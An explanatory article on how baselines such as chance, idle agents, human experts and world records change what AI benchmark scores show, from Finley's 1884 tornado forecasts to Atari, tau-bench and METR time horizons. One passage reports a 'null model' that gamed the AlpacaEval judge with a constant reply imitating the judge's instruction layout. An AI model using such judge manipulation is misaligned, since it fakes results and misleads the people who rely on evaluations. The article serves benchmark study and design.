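# Baselines for reading AI benchmark scores, transfer claims and dangerous-capability tests

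## What a baseline adds to a score

In artificial intelligence research, a baseline is any result that someone compares with a score to interpret it. The score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers. A score of 60% would be poor on a test where guessing earns 55%, but remarkable on one where specialists earn 40%. Baselines can come from random guessing, an agent that does nothing, human experts, a model without any earlier training, or people who work without AI. The choice of baseline often determines what a score seems to prove. Meteorologists argued over the same problem in the 1880s, and their case is small enough to check by hand.

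### Finley's tornado forecasts

Between March and May 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Each forecast was either "tornado" or "no tornado" for one district, and most covered eight hours. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the counts behind that percentage. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times (hits) and wrong 72 times (false alarms). He forecast no tornado 2,703 times and was right 2,680 times (correct negatives) and wrong 23 times (misses). In total, he was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. But tornadoes occurred on only 51 of those occasions. Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert had pointed out that a forecaster who always answered "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

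Finley and this imaginary forecaster disagree only on the 100 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado. Finley gains a point for each of the 28 hits and loses one for each of the 72 false alarms, so he ends up 44 points behind. Gilbert blamed the scoring, which treated forecasts of a tornado and of no tornado as equally difficult although tornadoes were very rare. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin after each tornado forecast and withdrawn about half of them. About 14 hits and 37 false alarms would have remained, and his score would have risen to 97.4% even though he had thrown away information.

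### The normalised score

The number that a task's scorer returns, in the task's own units, is the raw score. Two baselines turn it into a normalised score:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (reference score − floor)

The floor is the baseline that counts as 0 on the new scale, usually a score anyone could reach without skill. The reference score is the baseline that counts as 1, or 100%, and is often the score of a human or an expert system. A system halfway between the two gets 0.5, one worse than the floor gets a negative number, and one better than the reference gets more than 1.

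With "never" as the floor and a perfect record as the reference, Finley's score is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44/51, or about −0.86. Murphy also reproduces Finley's results by month and forecast period, and the same calculation on each group shows how little one can learn from the raw percentages.

| Forecasts | Finley correct | "Never" correct | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8 hours | 94.3% | 98.3% | −2.38 |
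| April, 8 hours | 98.2% | 98.5% | −0.21 |
| May, 8 hours | 98.6% | 97.5% | +0.43 |
| May, 16 hours | 95.2% | 98.1% | −1.60 |
| All | 96.6% | 98.2% | −0.86 |

The April forecasts and the eight-hour May forecasts differ by less than half a percentage point in raw accuracy, but April scores below the baseline of always forecasting "never" and May scores above it. The May result deserves some caution because it rests on 14 occasions with a tornado and a lead of six correct forecasts over that baseline.

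Meteorologists call a ratio of this form a skill score. In his reply to Finley, Gilbert used "skill" for the hits a forecaster has left after subtracting those expected by chance. *Forecast verification*, a reference website by meteorologists, gives the general formula as the forecast's score minus a reference forecast's score, divided by a perfect score minus the reference forecast's score. The word "reference" can mislead readers who move between the two fields, because a meteorologist's reference forecast corresponds to the floor, while the perfect score corresponds to the reference score. The floor is typically a forecast that, as EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores* puts it, requires no effort or knowledge to prepare, such as the long-term average for the date.

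Normalising does not repair a bad raw score. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle made this objection in 1888, after correcting Finley's percentage for chance himself. He thought averages over two such different kinds of forecast had no value to begin with, and that taking chance out of them "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". He had a point, because missed tornadoes and false alarms still count as equal errors in the −0.86, just as they do in the 96.6%.

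Gilbert and the logician C. S. Peirce changed the raw score instead. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (0.549) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had forecast one (0.026). This gives Finley 0.52 and "never" 0. Gilbert's measure gives Finley 0.22 and "never" 0. Finley's forecasts did contain information about tornadoes, since a tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and fewer than 1% of his other forecasts. The negative normalised score is correct, but it measures only whether Finley was right more often than someone who always forecast no tornado.

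### Moving one baseline at a time

"Always forecast no tornado" is a policy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward, a policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, write a policy as the probability of each action given the current state. A policy can be as simple as always pressing the same button.

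An episode is one complete run of a task from start to finish. In the Atari tests in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), an episode starts after a reset and stops when the game ends or after five minutes of play. Scores vary by chance between episodes, so researchers report a policy's average score over many of them. A floor set by a random policy is also an average over episodes, so it has its own sampling error.

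Changing the floor alone moves Finley's normalised score from −0.86 to +0.36. The higher score uses a forecaster who also calls 100 tornadoes but places them at random. That forecaster would be right about 2,656 times, or 94.7%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* accurately describes the +0.36 as a 36% improvement on chance.

"Never" is the better floor for judging percent correct because it is higher and requires no more skill. It is also the same for every forecaster, whereas this kind of chance floor depends on the forecaster's habits, so someone who predicted a tornado 500 times would have an easier floor to beat. *Forecast verification* likewise advises that random chance is usually not the best comparison in meteorology, and prefers the long-term average or the most recent observation.

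If a model scores 60% on a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25% and experts earn 90%, its normalised score is (60 − 25) / (90 − 25), or 0.54.

- **A new floor only.** Someone notices that always picking the longest option earns 40%. With that as the floor, the score is (60 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 0.40.
- **A new reference only.** With the floor back at 25%, a group of students who earn 70% replaces the experts. The score is now (60 − 25) / (70 − 25), or 0.78.

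Neither change alters the model's answers. Replacing the reference above the floor multiplies every system's normalised score by the same constant (here 65/45, or about 1.44), so no score changes sign and the ratios between scores stay the same. Raising the floor can push a score below zero. For example, a second model that scored 35% would drop from 0.15 to −0.10 when the floor rises from 25% to 40%.

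A higher floor lowers the normalised score of a system that does worse than the expert reference but raises the score of one that does better. A model with 95% on the same test goes from 1.08 to 1.10, even though the higher floor is a stricter baseline.

The choice of reference can matter just as much. Across 57 Atari games, Fan and Xiao's agent averaged 9,620% on a scale that sets a human reference at 100%, but it beat the human world record in only 22 of them. Only the world-record comparison supports a claim about the best human players.

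### Four claims and the comparison each needs

People cite scores in support of at least four different claims about an AI system, and each claim needs a comparison of its own.

A score is evidence that a system has learned something only if it is higher than the floor, which is the score of a policy without any skill.

The claim that a system matches people requires people's scores on the same tasks, under conditions similar enough to compare. It also requires specifying which people, as the students and experts in the example show.

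Developers usually train a large model in stages. In pre-training, the first and most general stage, the model learns from a large body of data, such as text from the web. To show that pre-training improved a result on a new task, a researcher needs a scratch control, which is the same model trained on that task without pre-training, starting from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The transfer gain is the difference between the pre-trained model's score and the control's.

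Testing the claim that an AI system makes a person more able to do harm requires comparing what people can do with the system to what the same kind of people can do without it. Researchers measure this difference, called uplift, in studies with a control group. The claim comes up most often about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

The invented test can illustrate all four. Suppose its questions concern laboratory work, a scratch control scores 57%, and researchers also ask 80 volunteers to carry out a laboratory procedure, half of them with the model's help.

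| Claim | Comparison | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| It has learned something | Model 60%, best floor 40% | 20 points above |
| It matches people | Model 60%, experts 90% | 30 points below |
| Earlier training helped | Model 60%, scratch control 57% | 3 points above |
| It makes a person more able | 12 of 40 succeed with it, 11 of 40 without | One person more |

A press release could truthfully report the first row, but a reader who took it as support for the other three would be wrong about the second and have very little evidence for the third and fourth. Repeating the test with more questions would not help, because the missing information is about other people and another model.

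How a system compares with one baseline does not determine how it compares with another. A system can match people without having learned anything if the people are bad at the task. In the Atari game Asterix, Bellemare and colleagues' human beginner scored 620 points, while an agent that repeated a single action scored 650. A system can also match experts but gain nothing from pre-training, if a control trained from scratch matches them too. And pre-training can greatly improve a system that still performs far below any human.

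Inferring a model's effect on a person from its own score is the step with the gravest consequences, and weather forecasters also addressed this problem early. Stephenson finds skill in Finley's forecasts but adds that this does not imply any value for those who used them. That value depends on costs that the counts don't include. If acting on a warning costs C, a tornado without warning costs L, and acting on the warning averts the whole loss, then Finley's 100 warnings cost 100C and save 28L. They are worth having, compared with no warnings, when L is more than about 3.6 times C. So although the forecasts had a lower percent correct than never forecasting a tornado, they could have been worth acting on for a town with cheap shelters but not for one that had to shut its factories.

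Even that comparison overstates the value of the forecasts, because people without them could still judge the danger themselves. Murphy credits an 1890 paper by a writer named Nichols with the correct method, which is to compare the gains and losses of people who decide by the forecasts with those of people who decide by experience and the look of the sky. If everyone had already taken shelter because of the sky on 25 of Finley's 28 hits, the forecasts deserve credit for the other three. Murphy thought that some meteorologists still misunderstood this in the 1990s.

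A model that scores at expert level on questions about a dangerous procedure may add little for a person who could find the answers in a textbook, or whose main obstacle is a lack of manual skill. A modest score is not reassuring either, because a model well below the experts might still give a novice the one step they could not work out alone. *Forecast verification* describes a similar case, in which a weather model correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Most standard measures would rate the forecast as poor, yet it could be very valuable to the person who writes the public forecast.

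## Random and do-nothing baselines

Policies that need no skill, such as guessing or always picking the longest option, can get very different scores, so an evaluator has to choose which one to use as the baseline.

A random baseline is the average score of a policy that picks every action or answer at random, usually with equal probabilities. A constant-action baseline is the score of a policy that repeats one action in every situation. A do-nothing, or no-op ("no operation"), baseline is the score of a policy that takes no action or submits nothing. If the allowed actions include doing nothing, then doing nothing is itself a constant action, so the best constant action scores at least as well. A random policy can score higher or lower than both.

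### Three simple agents on Atari games

Bellemare and colleagues ran simple policies alongside learning agents on 55 Atari games. The joystick has nine positions, each with the button pressed or not, which gives 18 actions. Their Random agent draws one of these on every frame. Const repeats a single action for a whole episode, and its reported score is the best that any of the 18 actions achieved in that game. Perturb takes one fixed action with probability 0.95 and otherwise draws at random from all 18, and its reported score is likewise the best of its 18 versions. The three baselines therefore cover 37 policies.

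The table gives average scores for nine of the games, with the best of five learning agents in the last column.

| Game | Random | Const | Perturb | Best learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 650 | 338 | 987 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 160 | 451 | 665 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 | 19.1 |
| Boxing | −1 | −25 | −10 | 44 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 0 | 148 | 6,459 |
| Zaxxon | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3,365 |
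| Tennis | −24.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Double Dunk | −15.6 | 0.0 | −20.3 | −13.1 |
| Journey Escape | −18,202 | 0 | −10,694 | −8,441 |

In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best policy was to do nothing. In Tennis, an agent that never serves never loses a point, so the episode ends 0–0 at the five-minute limit. Random eventually serves and then loses heavily, scoring −24.0. The best learning agent scored −0.1, which is far better than Random but slightly worse than doing nothing. In Journey Escape, the best learning agent lost less than half as many points as Random but still finished more than 8,000 points behind an agent that did nothing.

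In Boxing, by contrast, random play beats doing nothing. The score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the opponent attacks whether or not the player moves. Repeating any single action, including doing nothing, ends at −25 or worse, whereas random moving and punching comes close to a draw. In H.E.R.O., repeating a single action earns no points because progress takes several different actions, while random play hits on enough useful combinations to score 712. Doing nothing therefore does better when a player can lose points only by taking part, and random play does better when the player loses points anyway or when scoring requires a mixture of actions.

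A random baseline's score can depend on exactly how "random" is defined. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the best constant action is presumably to keep pushing up. The Random baseline draws a new action 60 times a second, so it almost never holds a direction for long, and it scores 0.0. The learning agents chose an action only every five frames. A policy that kept each randomly chosen action for a full second would also be random, but would probably get a different score. A random baseline is fully defined only when its author states the list of actions, their probabilities and how often the policy draws a new one.

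Bellemare and colleagues report that learning agents did better than the simple agents in 40 of the 55 games. In their full results, Random was best in only two of the other 15 (Asteroids and Video Pinball). Const was best in nine and Perturb in four, and both policies press the same control at least 95% of the time. With Random as the only comparison, the best learning agent would have won 52 games instead of 40 and tied one, Skiing, at 0.0.

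### No-op starts

Atari papers also use "no-op" to describe how a test game begins. In a no-op start, the evaluator leaves the controls alone for a random number of frames, often up to 30 (half a second of play), and then the agent plays the rest of the game. A column headed "no-op starts" therefore lists the agent's results and doesn't show how an idle player would do.

Starting each game with a random number of idle frames varies the situation in which the agent takes over. The practice exists because the early Atari test environment was deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always produced the same game. An agent could therefore do well by memorising one long sequence of moves. In Bellemare and colleagues' results, Const's scores are whole numbers in all 55 games, while the averages for Random and Perturb mostly are not. We would expect this if every run of a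 fixed action plays out identically.

### Chance and majority class

For language models, the simplest case is a multiple-choice test, where a random guess among k options is right with probability 1/k. If the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/k over the questions. For example, a test with equal numbers of two-option and four-option questions has a chance level of 37.5%.

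The majority-class baseline always gives the most common answer, as Gilbert's imaginary forecaster did by never predicting a tornado. Suppose 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes". Someone who tosses a coin gets 50% on average. Someone who answers "yes" at random 70% of the time, to match the true proportion, averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Someone who always answers "yes" gets 70%. The expected accuracy of any policy that ignores the questions is a weighted average of the answers' frequencies, so it can't exceed the largest frequency. On a test marked by percent correct, the majority-class baseline therefore scores at least as high as random guessing does on average.

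The majority-label baseline is not always the strongest, because a model that sees the answer options but not the question can use clues such as option length to beat every policy that ignores both. Evaluators should also choose the majority label using data other than the test itself. On a small test, an answer may be the most common only by chance, and anyone who picks it after seeing the answers is using information the model did not have.

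### The best of many guessers

The chance level is the expected score from guessing randomly once on each question. Researchers often try several prompts on the same questions and report the best result, which is more likely to be high by luck than the result of a single attempt. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes comparing the best result with the maximum random baseline, which is the expected best score among as many random guessers as there were prompts.

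The calculation is short. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right. The probability that all of t independent guessers do so is F(k) multiplied by itself t times, written F(k)^t. The expected best accuracy is then

maximum random baseline = (1/n) × the sum, for k from 0 to n − 1, of (1 − F(k)^t)

A model that guesses at random on a test of 20 four-option questions gets 5 right on average, or 25%. If it takes the test with ten different prompts, guessing independently each time, its best score averages 8.1 correct answers, or 40.4%. Each attempt has an 89.8% chance of getting no more than 7 right, so the chance that all ten stay at 7 or below is 0.898^10, or about 34%. At least one of the ten therefore scores 8 or more, or at least 40%, in roughly two cases out of three.

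If a model scores 45% on this test with its best prompt, and experts score 90%, its normalised score is 0.31 with the ordinary chance floor and 0.09 with the maximum random baseline. The two baselines get closer as the number of questions increases. The best of ten random guessers is expected to score about 30% on 200 questions and about 27% on 1,000.

Yauney and Mimno applied this correction to six language models on 16 tasks, choosing the best example questions for each prompt. More than a fifth of the results that beat ordinary chance did not beat the higher baseline.

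The formula can also be too strict, because it assumes independent guessers. Ten prompts to one model tend to produce many of the same answers, so the model has fewer than ten independent chances to score well by luck. If there are enough questions, a cleaner solution is to choose the prompt on one set and test it once on another, which makes the ordinary chance level the right baseline again.

### An agent that returns immediately

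The best-known tests of recent models are agentic, meaning that the model uses tools over many steps to complete a task. These tests have no fixed set of answer options from which to calculate a chance score. Random tool calls would hardly ever complete a task such as making a booking, but the floor may still be above zero.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested that assumption on tau-bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent can look up or change database records but must follow the company's policy. The grader compares the final database with the one the reference solution produces, and in some tasks also searches the agent's replies for required text.

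Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable. A good agent looks up the ticket, reads the rule and refuses. The reference solution therefore leaves the database unchanged, and the task has no required text. An agent that returns immediately, without reading anything, also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

An idle agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks, and it gets the same result on every attempt. Agentic benchmarks often report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the share that it solves every time. On the airline tasks, an idle agent scores 38% on both for any k. If an agent's results vary, its pass^k falls as k grows, so the idle agent's score becomes higher relative to it.

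Another unskilled policy, printing the entire database, beats doing nothing. It also passes a few tasks where the required text is something trivial, such as "4", and scores 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail.

A second count of the idle agent's retail passes was lower. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran an empty record of actions through the published scoring code and found that it passed 5 of 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. A rate of 6.0% would mean about seven. The two papers describe the same criterion, a task that needs neither a database change nor any required output, and neither explains the difference. They may have used different copies of the benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found two copies of the airline tasks whose reference solutions differed on 3 of 50, and a later release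 of the successor benchmark, tau²-bench, changed the grading criteria of 14 airline tasks. Nobody has shown that the retail tasks changed in a similar way. It is safer to measure the floor on the same copy used to score the model.

### An airline score recomputed

An agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, resolved 35% of the airline tasks. With the idle agent's 38% as the floor and 100% as the reference, its normalised score is (35 − 38) / (100 − 38), or −0.05. With the database-printing agent as the floor, it is −0.08. An agent that resolved 60% of the tasks would score 0.35 with the idle agent as the floor.

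As with Finley's forecasts, a negative score does not prove a lack of skill. The idle agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks. An agent that passed 9 of those 19 and 9 of the other 31 would have a raw score of 36%, below the idle agent's 38%, even though it had completed nine tasks that the idle agent cannot. Scoring the two groups of tasks separately, instead of using a single floor for the whole set, would show this.

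An idle agent's score also depends on how it ends the conversation. Liu examined airline results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents. One general-purpose scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader. The grader ran on only 51% of its episodes, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. An idle agent that always stopped this way would score 0, compared with 38% when the grader runs.

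Liu then graded the missing episodes on the 41 tasks whose reference solution queries or changes the database. The scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with a scaffold written for the benchmark. Most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, so an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. The correction is fair because the rival scaffold had already been getting the same credit, but an agent that did nothing would also get many of the recovered passes. The 38% floor does not apply directly to these figures because they exclude nine of the 50 tasks.

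Benchmark builders could catch most of this by running an idle agent before release. Zhu and colleagues recommend such a check. Nine of the ten agentic benchmarks they assessed reported no result for any trivial agent. The exception, a test of general assistants named GAIA, reported results for a plain search engine.

### Constant answers and automatic judges

Many chat benchmarks use a second language model, the judge, to decide which of two answers is better. Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "null model", which gives the same reply to every request. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each reply with that of a reference model, the null model reached a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's usual correction for length. Its reply was unrelated to the requests but imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, which misled the judge about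 what to compare.

In a list published the following year, Zhu and colleagues ask builders to measure a judge's accuracy and consistency, and to design it to withstand manipulative input. They also describe a failure that involved no manipulation, in which the judge for WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks with no possible answer.

A conventional scoring program can make a similar mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. They submitted an empty data file with a well-formed description and a tidy activity log, and it scored 0.648 out of 1. The correct records scored 0.987. A system that scores 0.80 is therefore less than halfway from an empty file to the correct records.

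### Tests that count only harm

If a test's score is the share of episodes without a harmful action, an agent that never acts gets 100%, even though it exercises no judgement and does nothing useful.

The refusal tasks in tau-bench are a documented case. They are meant to test whether an agent will break company policy under pressure from a customer, but the grader can detect only forbidden changes to the database. The idle agent therefore passes every one of these tasks without opening the booking, reading the policy or answering the customer. If someone published these tasks separately as a compliance test, an agent that read the policy and applied it correctly 95% of the time would rank below the idle agent.

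Benchmarks that measure harm should also report useful work, preferably on pairs of similar requests where the agent should grant one and refuse the other. On the full airline set, the idle agent makes no forbidden changes but fails 62% of the tasks, which a harm score alone would not show. Measuring only useful work can miss harm. Zhu and colleagues note that OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, checks only the parts of the system that matter to the task, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass.

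### Choosing the floor

A workable rule is to list, before testing the model, every policy that would count as unskilled under the claim, then run them all on the same tasks with the same scorer and take the highest score as the floor. The list should normally include doing nothing, giving the same answer every time (for each possible answer), choosing at random and printing everything available. If the model's score is the best of several attempts, the random policy should get the same number of attempts.

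The claim has to be specified before the baseline is chosen, because it determines what counts as unskilled. On ComtradeBench, a fixed script without any language model scored 96.8 out of 100, and two leading models scored 97.5. The script is competent software that repeats failed requests and removes duplicates. It would make no sense as a floor for the claim that the whole system can collect data, but it is the right floor for the claim that the language model contributes something. The models beat it by 0.7 points.

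Fixed policies can also help test why an effect occurs. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a limited number of requests and cut the allowance partway through if the faults were escalating. Three models collected fewer records under escalating faults than under constant ones, losing 4.6 to 8.7 percentage points. A fixed policy that retried every failed request lost 9.6 points. The tight allowance was therefore enough to produce the effect, without any weakness in the models' decisions.

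One objection to using the strongest trivial policy as a baseline is that it is chosen with hindsight. Const is the best of 18 actions in each game, and no single policy achieves all of its scores, since the best action in Freeway is useless in Tennis. A learning agent has to find the right action by itself. In Freeway, the best learning agent scored 19.1, below Const's 21.0, but it had clearly learned something, because random play scores nothing in that game. An agent's own score before training is a better baseline for showing that it learned at all. Const is the right baseline for the stronger claim that the agent learned more than which single action to repeat.

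Deciding which policies count as trivial is also difficult. On ComtradeBench, a file of invented records in the correct format scored 0.987, the same as the true records. If inventing records counts as trivial, the floor equals the reference score and the formula divides by zero. The null model is also hard to classify, because its constant reply took considerable skill to write. Such results are reasons to repair the scorer, since no choice of floor will make its current scores meaningful.

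A high floor also magnifies small differences. With the script as the floor and 100 as the reference, one raw point on ComtradeBench becomes 31 points on a normalised 100-point scale. Floors also rise when someone thinks of a better trivial policy, so normalised scores from different years may not be comparable unless researchers also publish the raw scores and the result of each trivial policy.

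Finally, a strict floor is cautious only when the risk is overrating a model. In a test of dangerous capabilities, it makes the model look safer. Suppose a model completes 30% of the steps in a simulated attack and a trivial policy completes 25%. The five-point difference is the right evidence about the model's skill, but if those steps do real damage, a defender still has to deal with all 30%.

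## Human and expert reference scores

When the reference score on a normalised scale comes from a person, papers call the result a human-normalised score and treat 100% as "human level". The person may be a beginner, a professional tester, a specialist or a world-record holder. Some reference scores are averages over several people, and some exclude everyone who failed.

### One Seaquest score on three scales

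The best learning agent that Bellemare and colleagues tested on the Atari game Seaquest scored 665 points. Their human reference was a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game and averaged 156 points over five episodes. Random play scored 108, so the agent's normalised score is (665 − 108) / (156 − 108), or about 1,160%.

Later papers mostly use a far stronger player, a professional games tester who scored 42,054.7 on Seaquest. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) traces this set of human scores to the 2015 paper on DQN, an early agent that learned many Atari games with a single design. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) pairs the tester's score with a score of 68.4 for random play. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, the same agent gets (665 − 68.4) / (42,054.7 − 68.4),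 or 1.4%.

| Human reference | Reference score | Random score | Agent with 665 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, 2013 | 156 | 108 | 1,160% |
| Professional tester | 42,054.7 | 68.4 | 1.4% |
| World record | 999,999 | 88.2 | 0.06% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the protocols differed. Most later papers let agents play for 30 minutes per episode, while Bellemare and colleagues allowed five. In games where a good player never dies, six times as much play earns about six times as many points. The three random scores also come from different papers. But these differences could not explain the gap between the two people, since even six times the beginner's score would be only 936.

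The beginner is an unstable reference because their score of 156 is so close to random play. Lowering the floor from 108 to 68.4 cuts the agent's score from 1,160% to 681% on the beginner's scale, but only moves it from 1.3% to 1.4% on the tester's scale. In Boxing, the beginner did slightly worse than random play (−2 against −1), so the denominator is negative. The best learning agent, with 44 points, would score about −4,500%, and a weaker agent would score higher.

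As in Asterix, repeating the single best action beat the beginner in Seaquest, by 160 points to 156. Bellemare and colleagues described the player and wrote that they were not trying to provide accurate human benchmarks. Quoting 1,160% as evidence of superhuman play would be a mistake.

The labels for the later reference are less helpful. Toromanoff and colleagues call the tester's scores a "beginner" baseline, and Fan calls them the "human average", although both give the same Seaquest score, 42,054.7. A reader who saw only the labels could think the scores came from two different people or from a large group.

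### World records

Many Atari papers have used the tester's scores to claim superhuman performance. Toromanoff and colleagues checked such claims against world records for 58 games from the website Twin Galaxies. On the tester's scale, the records have a median of about 4,400%, compared with about 200% for Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combined DQN with six improvements. With the records as the reference, Rainbow's median is 4.2%, and it beats the record in two games.

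Agent57, published in 2020, outscored the tester in all 57 games of the usual set. By Fan's calculation it averages 126% on the record scale, although a few very high scores can produce such an average. The agent mentioned earlier, which Fan helped to develop, broke 22 records, the most of any agent in Fan's review. Yet it scores below the tester in seven games, including Montezuma's Revenge (2,500 points against 4,753) and Private Eye (15,100 against 69,571). Its results are therefore evidence that a system can beat every recorded human at some games, but not that it can beat a particular tester at every game, as Agent57 did.

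World records are an odd standard because a record is the best run anyone has submitted, whereas an agent's score is usually an average over many episodes. Comparing the two is like comparing one random guesser with the best of ten. Record holders also played for hours. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent beat no records when each game stopped after five minutes, one with a 30-minute limit and four without a limit. Fan still prefers a 30-minute limit because an agent can go round in circles forever in games such as Kangaroo.

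A record also depends on the game's popularity and design. The listed record for Star Gunner is 77,400, and Rainbow scored 127,029. This seems more likely to be because few people competed for the record than because Rainbow was unusually good at the game. The Seaquest record of 999,999 looks like the highest number the score counter can display. For a few games, including Enduro, Toromanoff and colleagues had to extrapolate a score from a record in another unit, such as distance travelled.

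The comparison can also be unfair to people, because an agent can get more practice than any record holder could have had. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, which Fan converts to 52.7 years of continuous play, longer than Atari games had existed.

Comparing a system with the best human players still requires record scores, but showing that it plays as well as a competent person requires scores from several players of known experience. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) still uses the older kind of scale, dividing differences between agents by the gap between human and random play. This puts games with different units on one scale, and the human doesn't need to represent anyone in particular for that purpose.

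### Experts with a time budget

An expert's score on a research or engineering task means little without a time limit, because people keep improving their work for as long as they have time. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from the research organisation METR, consists of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks. One is to make a training script run faster without changing its behaviour, and another is to repair a partly scrambled language model.

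Each task has a starting solution, which scores 0, and a reference solution, which scores 1. Human experts and AI agents both try to improve on the starting solution and get a score on this scale. A score of 1 therefore means doing as well as the reference solution, and the experts' average can be above or below 1.

In the paper that introduced RE-Bench, Wijk, Lin and colleagues compared experts and agents at several time budgets. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents made quick progress and then gained little from extra time, while the experts needed time to understand the problem. Reporting only the two-hour or only the 32-hour result would have made one side look like the clear winner.

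Newer benchmarks have kept the form of the scale but changed what its numbers mean. *AutoLab* (2026) gives agents two to 12 hours and also scores them against a human-written solution. According to *AIM* (2026), matching that solution earns 0.5, and surpassing it can earn up to 1. A score of 0.6 therefore beats the human solution on AutoLab but falls short of the reference on RE-Bench.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, sets 100% at an estimate of what current technology can achieve. For some tasks this is an exact maximum, such as solving every chess puzzle. For others it is a physical limit on a chip's speed, a small margin over the best known design, or a target the task's author chose. *OWE-Bench* uses the same formula as for Atari, but warns that its scores "are not percentages of human capability".

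When the reference comes from people, researchers have to decide how to combine different people's attempts. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in experimental research, recruited 24 specialists and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. If experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the typical expert, and the best of five is 1.16 above. A task therefore has a higher baseline when more people attempt it, even if they are no more skilled.

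Benchmark designers also choose how much AI the humans can use. In TasteVal, the experts and the AI systems under test used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to write their code, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which isolates the skill being tested. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant running the same model. Its human scores therefore measure people working with AI, and comparing them with the AI's scores shows whether the person still adds anything.

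Two people attempted each AppSci-Bench task, with a soft limit of four hours. The agent did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks. Its score was the average of three successful builds, so any failed builds did not count against it. This makes the humans' lead more convincing, although two people per task is a very small sample.

### From human times to time horizons

METR also measures a task's difficulty by timing how long people take to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They combined about 170 tasks: the seven RE-Bench tasks, 97 software tasks from the HCAST collection, and 66 tasks that take a person only seconds.

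The calculation starts by giving each task a human time, t. A curve then relates each model's chance of success to that time:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each model, the fit finds the time horizon, h, and the parameter β, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%.

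If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the probability simplifies to h / (h + t). A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The real models were a little less reliable than this, because their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

For HCAST tasks, t is the geometric mean of the times of only the successful human runs. The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product, and it gives less weight to very slow runs than an ordinary average. Suppose ten professionals attempt a task, and four finish in two, three, four and six hours while the others give up after eight. The task gets a rating of about 3.5 hours, even though most of the professionals could not finish it in eight.

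Of 558 human attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, and the success rate on the longer tasks was often below half. Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the failures out of their task-length ratings. Measuring how people's success depends on time would take far more attempts, and many failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or lack of the right expertise. METR's payment scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task where they could earn more. Kwa and colleagues accept that leaving out failures makes the ratings too short, which understates what models can do.

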